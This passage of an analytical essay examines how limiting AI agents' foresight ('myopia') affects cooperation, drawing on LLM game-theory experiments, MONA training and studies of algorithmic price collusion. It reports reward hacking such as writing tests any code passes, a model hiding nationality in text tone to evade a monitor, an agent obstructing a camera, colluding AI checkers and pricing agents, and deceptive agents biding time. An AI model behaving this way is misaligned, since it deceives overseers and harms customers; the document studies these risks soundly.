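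Blue jays are very different from purchasing agents, but the experiment separates the chance of future dealings from the weight an individual gives to later rewards, which studies of people usually don't do. The birds with a reciprocating partner could gain from future cooperation in both treatments, but they cooperated only when the pull of immediate food was weaker. A myopia rule would make agents give less weight to later rewards, which would push them away from this kind of cooperation.

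### Cooperation that the future doesn't explain

In the results so far, cooperation has mostly fallen when the future stopped mattering, but some models still cooperate. The last round of a game with a known end is a good test of this, because an agent's actions in that round can't affect its later payoffs. Affonso's dilemmas lasted ten rounds, as the prompt stated. The table shows the share of games in which some of the models cooperated in the last round.

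| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated in about half of the ninth rounds and almost never in the tenth, so nearly all of their cooperation seems to have depended on what their partner might do next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in the tenth round as in the ninth. If a myopia rule changed only how much weight these models gave the future, it would probably end Gemini's cooperation and leave much of Claude's in place.

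The exact percentages deserve some caution, because all the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against fixed programs, and the figures include a few games that aren't true dilemmas. The Claude models also didn't cooperate indiscriminately. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 5% of the time after it defected. An agent that repays past behaviour out of habit could go on doing so with a δ of 0, because the habit depends on what its partner has already done.

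GPT-4o Mini had even less reason to cooperate in Zhu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma version, where no pair met twice and each meeting was in effect a one-shot game. It still cooperated 91% of the time without any messages. But when the instructions said which round would be the last, it cooperated only 23% of the time, although this should make no difference to an agent whose partners never return and never talk. Cooperation that changes with such irrelevant details would be a poor basis for a market.

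Repetition can also lower cooperation. The four leading Claude models that Affonso tested all cooperated in every first round, but by the ninth round they cooperated in only 56% to 65% of games. This is largely what reciprocity should produce, since many of their opponents were programs that defect, and repeated play lets an agent punish a defector by withholding cooperation.

Once cooperation breaks down, agents with long memories may never resume it. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four kinds of dilemma for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. It varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Longer memories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21%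 when it could see 80.

The agents had a strong incentive to cooperate, but they kept responding to old defections in the record. When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, cooperation recovered substantially, so the content of the record had caused much of the decline. Agents with no memory also did badly, and almost never cooperated in the public-goods and trust games. Cooperation was often highest when agents could remember a few rounds, which was enough to respond to a partner but not enough to keep responding to old defections.

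Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment here that comes closest to training a language model to be more patient. They trained Mistral-7B, a small model that had cooperated less when given a longer memory, on written reasoning about the long-term consequences of choices in the public-goods game. After training, its cooperation with 80 rounds of memory was 15 to 79 percentage points higher across the four games, three of which were not in the training data. This suggests that looking ahead helps to sustain cooperation. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a model on reasoning that looks just as far ahead but ends in defection about half the time.

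### Whether goodwill lasts as models improve

If models cooperate out of goodwill, a myopia rule would destroy less cooperation than the critical discount factors imply. Relying on goodwill is risky because it varies so much between models, as Malenfant found with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Across Affonso's 25 models, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some new versions have cooperated more than their predecessors, and others less.

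| Family, from older to newer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| Larger OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4) | 53.7% | 23.0% | 48.4% |
| Google Flash models (Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

If a firm had switched its purchasing agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the agent would have gone from cooperating half the time to hardly ever cooperating. A firm that upgraded through the Flash models would have seen cooperation increase. Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability did, and suggests that differences in training are responsible. The study can't show which part of the training matters.

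Gemini 3 Flash's higher average may reflect strategy rather than goodwill. Affonso found that the newest Google models cooperate during the game and then defect at the end, which is a sensible strategy with a partner that reciprocates. An average over ten rounds can't show whether an agent would cooperate with no future at stake, which would matter a great deal under a myopia rule.

Better reasoning might make models less willing to cooperate. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models were more likely to free-ride in public-goods games. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, the thinking version of DeepSeek never donated when donating was no longer worthwhile. Anwar and Georgalos report that, in earlier experiments, the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly changed their cooperation when the chance of another round changed.

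But Affonso found no such decline when comparing models with and without a thinking mode. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, at 36.6% compared with 31.0%.

Different instructions may explain why thinking mattered in one study and had little effect in the other. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to care only about their own payoff. Affonso gave the models the rules, the history and a question, with no system prompt. A model that reasons well will be better at following an instruction to be selfish, including working out when cooperation no longer benefits it. Without that instruction, extra thinking may leave the model's existing disposition mostly unchanged. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

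If instructions matter this much, agents will probably show less goodwill in real deployments than in games played without instructions. A firm is likely to tell its purchasing agent to keep spending down, and a capable agent may take that as a reason to send cheap parts whenever the other side can't retaliate. Before relying on an agent's goodwill, an operator can give the agent its real instructions, announce which order will be the last, and see what it sends.

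## What different myopia rules remove and what they leave

Under the strictest myopia rule, an agent treats every order as if it were the last. Other myopia rules let the agent consider much more of the future. Judging a myopia rule therefore requires knowing how far ahead the agent may look, and whether the limit applies to its training or to the trained agent's reasoning.

*IID vs Myopia*, a post from the AI safety research community, expresses the first of these as a set of weights, one for each reward a decision might affect. In absolute myopia, the decision's own reward has a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0. In episodic myopia, every reward in the same episode (a self-contained stretch of activity, such as one game or task) has a weight of 1, and all later rewards have a weight of 0. Ordinary discounting has no such cut-off unless δ is 0.

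Developers can apply either limit to training. If the limit is the present action, training adjusts each action using only its own reward. If the limit is the episode, training also counts later rewards, up to the end of the episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its results, usually has the episode limit already.

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself gives no weight to later consequences when it decides. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it. An inspector can check a training method by reading the code, but an agent's reasoning is much harder to check.

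| Where the limit applies | How far the agent may look | Conventions | Documenting work for the next agent | Honest trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Present action | Survive | Lost | Lost |
| Reasoning | Episode | Survive | Survives if the benefit comes within the episode | Survives if the episode covers enough orders |
| Training | Present action | Survive | No longer rewarded, may persist as a habit | No longer rewarded, may persist as a habit |
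| Training | Episode | Survive | Rewarded within the episode | Rewarded within the episode |

The table assumes that nobody rewards documentation or honesty for its own sake. It also covers only agents without goodwill.

### How long the limit is

Suppose a rule tells purchasing agents to ignore everything beyond the current episode. If episodes end at random after an average of 200 orders, δ is 0.995, well above the 0.5 that honest trade requires, so the rule would remove almost no reciprocity or collusion. If both agents know which order is the last, theory predicts that honest trade will collapse, although some of the models Affonso tested kept cooperating until just before a known end.

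A limit can also move forward with the agent. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version in which the agent always counts the next M steps and nothing after them, so it never reaches a last order. Against a partner that follows grim trigger, an agent that counts those steps in full gets 3(M + 1) from honest trade and 5 + M from cheating. The two are equal when M is 1, and honest trade is better from M = 2 onwards, so an agent that looks only two orders ahead can trade honestly.

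The unit of the limit matters too. If a rule lets agents count consequences for only one day, a purchasing agent that orders monthly can't count even its next order, but a pricing agent that resets its price every minute can count the next 1,440 rounds. Such a rule would end the purchasing agent's honest trade and still leave pricing agents patient enough to fix prices.

A slightly longer limit can also make an agent worse at its job. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent chooses between a path that pays 1, then −10, then 100, and a path that pays −1, then 10, then −100. If it looks one step ahead, it picks the first path and ends up with 91. If it looks two steps ahead, the second path seems better (9 against −9), so it picks that one and ends up with −91. If it looks three steps ahead, it picks the first path again.

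### How MONA works

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, limits training to the present step. To see what it changes, start with ordinary reinforcement learning, which favours the action with the highest value of

r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step and the other terms are the rewards the agent can expect at later steps. MONA keeps only r₀ and adds an approval score, A, to give the agent a reason to prepare for later steps. It favours the action with the highest value of

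r₀ + A.

An overseer, either a person or another model, sets A by judging how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer can think about the future for as long as it likes, but it must not base A on the action's actual results. The agent can still learn to act for the future, but only in ways the overseer could recognize as useful beforehand.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives this creates. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could get a higher score by controlling that thing directly. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to its effects, and the agent has a control incentive on an effect if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that effect, to something in its score. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, they run only through the action's immediate result, its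 immediate reward and the approval score. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a trick for later, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

They tested the method in three settings, including the coding task where ordinary training taught a model to write tests that almost any code would pass.

Another experiment involved loan applications. A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the first model to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English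 applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and the second model hardly ever objected. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers switched the nationality labels.

The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. An agent trained to look far ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do well, but they still found a limit on how far ahead it looked that allowed strong performance without cheating.

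In each of these tricks, an early step raises the reward for a later one. Documenting work for the next agent has the same structure. Myopic training removes the incentive for both the tricks and the documentation, so the overseer then has to restore the incentive to document.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the good strategies that MONA would miss with a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a leading professional in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring to MONA, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. That advice may not apply to the much more capable agents developed since.

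*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the main Camera Dropbox result against the original team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval scores, it never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%. This confirms the published figures, but the check did not independently repeat the full training.

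Perfect approval scores are available only in a toy setting, so Heath also trained simple models to score approval. The best agent trained with these scores never cheated either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. The agent may have learned too little to cheat or to do the task well. The result is therefore weak evidence about how MONA would perform with realistic approval.

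### When approval restores cooperation

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score equals the true value of what follows under the best possible plan, a MONA agent chooses as well as an agent with full foresight. So myopic training can in principle preserve all useful cooperation, but whoever sets the approval score has to judge the long-term consequences instead of the agent.

In the handover example, documentation gives up 1 now to gain 3 at the next step. An agent will learn to document its work if doing so raises its approval score by more than 1. An overseer who values the later gain at 3δ will raise the score by more than 1 if their δ is above one third. In the trade in parts, cheating gains 2 today and loses 2 on every later order. An overseer with a δ of 0.5 values those losses at exactly 2, so one with a higher δ will lower the score for cheating by enough to deter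 it. These thresholds are the same as before, but they now apply to the overseer's δ.

The overseer also has to understand why the action helps. It can use what it knows about a partner's past behaviour to predict that a cheated firm will take its business elsewhere, but it will probably miss benefits that only the agent can see. When agents do each other many small favours, working out each approval score could take more effort than the favours are worth.

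Approval can even restore cooperation that patience can't. An overseer that marks down any cheating will do so even on the last order and with partners the firm will never meet again. An agent trained this way could be more honest than a patient agent that cares only about profit.

The same calculation can bring back collusion. Suppose two firms sell identical goods at a high price and share the profit equally. A firm that undercuts gains the other half today but loses its own half in every later round, because a price war follows. An overseer who judges each price by its effect on the firm's long-run profit will approve of keeping the price high once the overseer's δ is above 0.5, as in the trade in parts.

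Whether this happens depends largely on who gets hurt. Two AI checkers that overlook each other's faults harm the overseer, who won't knowingly approve of it. But when two pricing agents keep prices high, customers are harmed and the overseer's own firm makes money. Approval therefore protects the overseer much better than it protects outsiders, and a regulator who relied on MONA to prevent price-fixing would also need rules about what overseers may approve.

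An automated overseer could restore collusion without anyone intending it. Farquhar and colleagues computed approval for the loan summaries by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task, then scoring its decision. The agent soon learned to pass on nationality through tone again, because the copy picked up the hints. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that an overseer who relies on a prediction market might reward a summary because traders had noticed the hidden nationality and expected a high score. An overseer that scored prices by simulating next month's profits could reward collusion in the same way.

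They expect approval to be safest when the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself and approves only steps that would help with that. This is also the most restrictive option. The agent can use more good strategies if the overseer approves any step whose usefulness it can see, even if it couldn't carry out the whole plan. An overseer that waits for the real outcome and rewards earlier steps based on it has recreated ordinary training.

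### Price collusion and its threshold

Suppose n firms sell identical goods and together earn a profit of 1 per round at the high price. Each gets 1/n. A firm that undercuts slightly takes the whole market, so d is close to 1, and after a price war each firm earns nothing, so p is 0. The critical discount factor is therefore the one in Ray's model:

(1 − 1/n)/(1 − 0) = 1 − 1/n.

To sustain a cartel, two firms need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Honest trade in parts also needs 0.5. If goods were always identical, a rule that cut δ to 0.6 would stop cartels of three or more firms and leave honest trade possible. But no limit on δ could stop a cartel of two without also stopping honest trade, because both need the same δ.

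Goods are rarely identical, and a firm that charges slightly less usually takes only some of its rival's customers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove for a simple market of this kind that the threshold rises with the price the firms try to hold. The market in their experiments has a different demand formula but shows the same pattern. In it, each unit costs $1 to supply, two competing sellers would each charge about $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.92. Applying the threshold formula to this market gives:

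| Price both sellers hold | Rise above the competitive price | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| $1.55 | 5% | 0.06 |
| $1.80 | 22% | 0.26 |
| $1.92 | 31% | 0.39 |

At a δ of 0.3, honest trade in parts is impossible, but two sellers could still keep prices 22% too high. Even at 0.1, they could keep prices slightly too high. Partly reducing patience could therefore destroy much of the useful exchange before it did much to reduce collusion between two firms. To be sure of removing such collusion, a rule would have to bring δ very close to zero.

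Simple programs learned to collude in this market well before language models did. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate. At a δ of 0.95, two of them gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior.

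When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ, the extra profit fell steadily, to 16% at 0.35. Up to about 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from the limited set of prices the programs could choose. Below 0.35 the extra profit rose slightly, which the theory doesn't predict. The researchers suggest this is because changing δ also changes how fast the programs learn.

Keppo and colleagues put language models in the same market. They didn't tell the agents how demand worked, but their prompts specified a δ of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic ones. Most experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller set used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table shows the average price relative to the competitive price.

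| Pair | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one myopic | +10% | +36% |
| Both myopic | about 0% | −29% |

The patient DeepSeek pairs settled on a price after about 195 rounds, far sooner than the Q-learning programs did. Making one agent myopic roughly halved the price rise with DeepSeek and reduced it by about a third with GPT-5-mini.

Surprisingly, some of the price rise remained with only one patient agent. One myopic partner is enough to end honest trade in parts, and it also ends collusion in the model from Keppo and colleagues, where sellers can choose only a high price or the competitive one. With a full range of prices, though, a myopic seller's best price today depends on what its rival charges. If the patient seller charges $1.65, the myopic one makes the most money today by charging about $1.55, which is still above the competitive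 price of $1.47. The patient seller also earns more than it would if both charged $1.47. A myopia rule that covered only some of the firms in a market would therefore leave customers paying too much.

In the DeepSeek run that the researchers describe in detail, the patient agent charged about $1.65, but the myopic one charged $1.60, slightly more than would have maximised its immediate profit. The myopic GPT-5-mini pairs charged too little, about $1.05, which was barely above cost, when either agent could have earned more that round by raising its price. Prompting an agent to use a δ of 0 evidently doesn't make it maximise its immediate profit exactly, and training might not either.

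Collusion can also fail between patient agents. Prices rose by 36% with three DeepSeek agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. All of the agents had a δ of 0.95, well above the 0.8 that five sellers of identical goods would need to sustain collusion, so impatience doesn't explain the smaller increases. Larger groups probably had more trouble settling on a common price.

An instruction not to collude worked at least as well as myopia in the GPT-5-mini tests. Prices set by the patient pairs fell from 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it, with no change in δ. Keppo and colleagues caution that firms may not want to add such an instruction and that regulators may not be able to check that they have. Those are serious problems for a regulator, but a company worried about collusion among its own agents has a reason to add the instruction and can check that it is there. It could try this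 before giving up all the cooperation that needs patience.

### High prices and bad conventions without patience

Prices can stay high without any threat of punishment. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 study in which Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had Q-learning programs choose how much to produce. The programs produced less than competing firms would, which keeps prices up. Programs with no foresight and no memory cut output even more than the others, although they could neither remember a deviation nor take later punishment into account.

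Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that high prices of this kind come from incomplete learning. They prove that in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition, Q-learning programs without memory end up at the competitive outcome in the long run if they keep experimenting a little. Developers usually reduce experimentation during training, so the programs can get stuck before they reach it.

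In their account, each program begins by undercutting the other. Each program's table overrates low prices because early estimates of later profit have inflated the entries. When low prices earn less than the table predicted, both programs jump back to higher prices and start undercutting again. Eventually they may happen to choose the same high price just as they are experimenting less. That price looks better than any alternative they still try, so they stay there.

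Patience matters here even though the programs can't punish each other, because a higher δ inflates the values in the table more. In Xu and Zhao's own simulations, the price rise disappeared as δ fell to 0. But they note that the programs in the 2008 work reached collusive outcomes even at a δ of 0. Those programs experimented differently. The better an action looked, the more often they chose it, instead of usually taking the one that looked best.

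A myopia rule would therefore prevent some of these failures but not others, and the more direct remedy is to let the programs keep learning. It is unclear how far this applies to language models. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, the myopic pairs priced at or below the competitive level, so there is little sign so far that they get stuck in the same way.

A fast enough response can also make collusion possible without patience. Suppose two sellers each use software that matches any price cut before customers have had time to buy. A seller that cuts its price still has half the market but earns less from it. Undercutting gains nothing even today, so d equals v and the sellers can keep the price high without patience. To stop this, a regulator would have to slow down the matching or ban it.

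Harmful conventions survive for the same reason as useful ones. Suppose a developer pays two AI checkers whenever their verdicts agree. If each expects the other to pass everything, each does best by passing everything, and faulty work gets through. This arrangement doesn't depend on later favours. Myopia could even make it last longer, because switching to an honest convention would bring some rounds of disagreement before any benefit. The developer would do better to pay the checkers for correct verdicts.

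### How a myopic agent might still act for the future

An agent can behave in far-sighted ways that its myopic training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. A model could carry out a long-term plan by imitating people in its training data, or because developers have given it a character with long-term aims. Myopic training at least gives the agent no further reward for such plans. An agent could also happen to take the first step of a trick because that step looked good on its own, then exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for tricks, because multi-step tricks are hard to find by accident.

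Choosing between trained agents can also bring patience back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tests learning methods with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. Defecting always raises the agent's reward now and lowers it at the next step, so a properly myopic agent should defect every time. Some supposedly myopic learners learned to cooperate with their future selves.

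This can happen when developers train many versions and copy the ones that do best over a long period. Even if each version learned only from immediate rewards, the copying favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward over the whole period. A company that trained its pricing agents myopically, then kept whichever earned the most each quarter, could end up selecting for collusion. It could avoid this by comparing versions on their immediate results, and it could test each agent in the same prisoner's dilemma before deploying it.

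Outsiders can also create incentives. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AI systems that pursue things like reward or continued deployment. Such systems often take little to satisfy, so someone other than the developer might win them over, possibly without breaking into the developer's project. An agent that cared only about its present action would ignore a promise of reward next week, but it might accept a reward given immediately. An agent might also acquire an ambitious long-term goal by chance, or by reflecting on what to do once it is deployed and the reward it used to seek no longer makes sense. Redwood Research notes that this might need to happen only once if agents share memory, because the goal could then spread. Restricting shared memory would make that harder, but it would also remove records that many useful forms of cooperation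 rely on.

Even an agent with a δ of 0 might cooperate because it doesn't know which position it is in. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes two agents in a prisoner's dilemma whose actions have a 50% chance of being swapped. In the trade in parts, each agent would then get 2.5 on average if one cheated the other. Sending sound parts becomes the better choice whether the other agent sends sound parts (3 against 2.5) or cheats (2.5 against 1). Developers can remove this doubt by telling each agent which position it is in. Doubt about whether it is still in training is harder to remove, and could give a myopic agent a reason to behave deceptively.

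The hardest case involves agents that expect similar agents to choose alike. In the post's button example, pressing the button gives an agent 1 point and takes 10 from its successor. An agent might reason that its predecessor was almost identical to itself, so if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too and it ends up with −9, whereas if it doesn't press, it probably gets 0. It therefore doesn't press, even though it gives no weight to the next episode. A deceptive system could use the same reasoning to wait for a better opportunity.

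One reply is that the predecessor has already chosen. An agent that counts only what its own action causes will press the button, because pressing adds 1 point whatever happened before. A commenter on the post argues that common training methods push agents towards this kind of reasoning, because these methods reinforce individual actions and defecting earns more in any given round. The post suggests designing agents that always reason this way, but says such an agent could have reason to modify itself, because agents that cooperate with their copies do better in many situations. *IID vs Myopia* adds that if an agent's decisions at different times cooperated with one another, they would act like one agent with long-term goals, and the difference between myopic and far-sighted agents would disappear.

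Training this reasoning out of agents would also remove some useful cooperation. Two purchasing agents that run on the same model could each conclude that the other will do whatever it does. Each would then choose between 3 for mutual honesty and 1 for mutual cheating, and both would send sound parts even with a δ of 0. To test for this reasoning, a developer could have an agent trade once with a copy of itself and once with a different model, telling it both times that no more orders will follow. If it is honest only with the copy, it probably expects the copy to choose as it does.

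## Estimating how much useful AI cooperation would be lost

The critical discount factor shows which of a company's arrangements a myopia rule would end. The loss also depends on how much those arrangements are worth, how well they work now and whether something else could replace them.

### The loss formula

An estimate starts by sorting the cooperation among a set of agents into classes, such as teamwork, coordination and dilemmas. Each class needs three numbers between 0 and 1:

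- w is the class's share of the value that all the cooperation would produce at its best.
- g is the part of the class's value that patient agents realise, minus the part that myopic agents realise.
- s is the part of this gap that other means, such as contracts, can recover.

The total loss is the sum over all the classes:

loss = Σ w × g × (1 − s)

Value here means how much cooperation improves agents' results, minus any harm to outsiders. A cartel's extra profit doesn't count, because it comes from its customers. The numbers also depend on how far ahead the rule lets agents look. If purchasing agents may look 200 orders ahead, g will be close to zero in most dilemmas.

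Suppose 100 pairs of patient agents trade in parts. In 70 pairs both agents are honest, and in 30 both cheat. An honest pair earns 6 points per order and a cheating pair earns 2, so the 100 pairs earn 480 points if each fills one order. They would earn 600 if every pair were honest and 200 if every pair cheated. The patient agents therefore gain 280 of the 400 points that honesty could add, a share of 0.7. If myopic agents always cheat, they gain none of those points, and g is 0.7.

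Comparing the myopic agents with perfect cooperation would give a g of 1, but it would count 30 pairs that were already cheating as losses caused by the rule. Patient agents often fall well short of perfect cooperation, as people did in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment when they couldn't chat with their AI partner.

Myopic agents may also cooperate more than theory predicts. When Zhu and colleagues cut δ from 0.99 to 0.1, donations fell by 71 percentage points among reasoning models but only 37 among chat models. A company's g in its dilemmas would be about 0.4 if its agents behaved like those chat models and about 0.7 if they behaved like the reasoning models.

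The donation rate can stand in for value because every donation adds the same 4 points, but the rate of sending sound parts can't. If each agent sends sound parts 70% of the time, independently of its partner, the pairs realise about 80% of the possible value, because a pair with one cheat still earns a total of 5. An estimate of g from an experiment should therefore use payoffs where the experimenters report them.

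### How much a single game puts at risk

For a single game, economists use a measure called the price of stability, defined here as the best possible total payoff divided by the total payoff in the best one-shot equilibrium. A value of 1 means that agents with no patience could, in principle, achieve the best possible total payoff.

| Game | Best possible total | Total in best one-shot equilibrium | Price of stability |
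|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Data formats | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Public goods, three players | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Trade in parts | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Joint service, quality 0 to 7 | 18 | 4 | 4.5 |

A high price of stability means that much would be lost without cooperation, but it doesn't mean that the agents need much patience. The joint service has a higher price of stability than the trade in parts, yet it needs a discount factor δ of only 1/8, while the trade needs 1/2.

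The measure also assumes that agents find the best equilibrium. Two hunters who settle on hares earn 4 in total instead of 8, even though the price of stability is 1. Dividing the best possible total by the total in the worst equilibrium gives the price of anarchy, which is 2 in the stag hunt. When the price of anarchy is high and the price of stability is 1, the agents need help choosing an equilibrium more than they need patience.

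Both ratios depend on which payoff is treated as zero. If each firm in the parts trade also earned 10 from an unrelated business, the price of stability would fall from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.2, even though cheating would do the same damage. The loss formula therefore includes only the gains from cooperation.

### Recovering the loss with a deposit

Before each order, the two firms could each leave a deposit with an escrow service, which holds money for both sides and pays it out on terms they have agreed. An agent that sends cheap parts forfeits its firm's deposit. With a deposit of 2.5, the payoffs become:

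| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| First agent defects | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does (3 against 2.5 if the other cooperates, 0 against −1.5 if it cheats), so even an agent with a δ of 0 sends sound parts. Any deposit above 2 would work, because an agent gains 2 by cheating an honest partner.

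A smaller deposit, between 1 and 2, turns the parts trade into a game called Chicken, in which each agent does best by cheating an honest partner and by being honest with a cheat. One firm could then end up supplying sound parts and getting cheap ones back. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) maps how changes in payoffs turn one two-player game into another, including the prisoner's dilemma into Chicken.

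Bruns notes that penalties for defecting raise the questions of how to detect violations and how to ensure enforcement. If the escrow service catches a cheat with probability q and wrongly penalises an honest agent with probability f, the deposit must be above 2/(q − f). If the service catches half of all cheats and never penalises an honest agent, the deposit must be above 4. If it catches 80% of cheats and wrongly penalises 5% of honest agents, the threshold is about 2.7. If the service can't tell sound parts from cheap ones, q equals f and no deposit is large enough.

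If an agent is myopic and looks no further than the end of the current order, the escrow service has to inspect the parts and settle the deposit before the order closes. Patient agents can wait until a machine breaks down and then stop buying from whoever supplied the part, so they need neither an inspector nor an escrow service.

Suppose inspection costs each firm 0.5 per order. Honest trade then pays each firm 2.5 instead of 3, while firms that cheat each other in a market without deposits still get 1 each. The deposit recovers 1.5 of the 2 points that honesty adds, or 75%. If inspection cost more than 2 per order, the firms would be better off letting their agents cheat each other. Tying up money in deposits adds to the cost, and small firms may not have the money to spare.

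In this example, the deposit does slightly better than the patient agents did, since they realised only 70% of the value. Patient agents could use deposits too, so the improvement would be available without a myopia rule. An estimate of the value lost to the rule therefore shouldn't let s go above 1.

Deposits are one way to recover value. Courts can also enforce contracts, a platform can release payment when the goods arrive, and an overseer who approves of honest dealing can reward it at once. All of these methods require someone who can judge the agent's actions soon enough for the agent to care. For the class as a whole, s is therefore roughly the share of dilemmas, by value, in which someone can do this at an acceptable cost.

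### Two rough base rates

The weights are harder to find than the gaps. One rough guide to how much cooperation takes place in dilemmas is how common dilemmas are elsewhere.

The simplest games have two players with two choices each. In 1966 Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer listed every such game in which each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. They treated games as the same if they differed only in which player was which or how the choices were ordered. Williams, who extended the count to larger games, confirms that there are 78.

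According to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), Rapoport and Guyer classed the prisoner's dilemma as the only game with a strongly stable equilibrium that leaves both players worse off than they could be, which would make 1 game in 78 a dilemma. Their category excludes any game in which a player could draw the other away from the bad equilibrium by switching first. Players who choose once and simultaneously can't do this, so a wider count fits the one-shot test better.

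Suppose mutual defection is an equilibrium and both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Each player must then rank mutual cooperation above mutual defection, and mutual defection above cooperating alone. Defecting alone can go in any of four positions in that ranking. Only a player that ranks it first is tempted to defect from mutual cooperation.

If neither player is tempted, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. A game with only the bad equilibrium therefore needs at least one tempted player, whose partner can have any of the four rankings. This gives 4 games out of 78, or about 5%. Bruns's list of payoffs for all the games gives the same number. If each asymmetric game counts twice, once for each way of assigning the roles, the count is 7 out of 144.

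A 5% weight for dilemmas would be very reassuring, but the figure has several problems. Bruns points out that games would occur in these proportions if payoffs were random, and that how often they occur in practice is an empirical question. Bruns still thinks the count suggests that social dilemmas are relatively rare and that situations rewarding cooperation may be much more common.

But agents don't meet at random. Two firms' agents usually deal with each other because both firms expect to gain. Suppose we count only the games with an equilibrium that is worse for both players than some other outcome. There are 10. Six are versions of the stag hunt, where the better outcome is also an equilibrium, and the other four are the games with a tempted player. Counting only these games raises the share of dilemmas from 5% to 40%, without any new evidence about the world.

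The catalogue of 78 games also leaves out ties. Allowing them raises the count to 726 and adds the corridor, because a robot there does equally well on either side. *TMGBench* (2024), a set of game-theory tests for language models, lists 18 of the 144 games as having no equilibrium in which both players make a definite choice. One of these could describe a buyer that wants to inspect only if the seller is cheating and a seller that wants to cheat only if the buyer isn't inspecting. Both might prefer honest trade without inspections, but that can depend on the sizes of the payoffs, which a ranking doesn't include.

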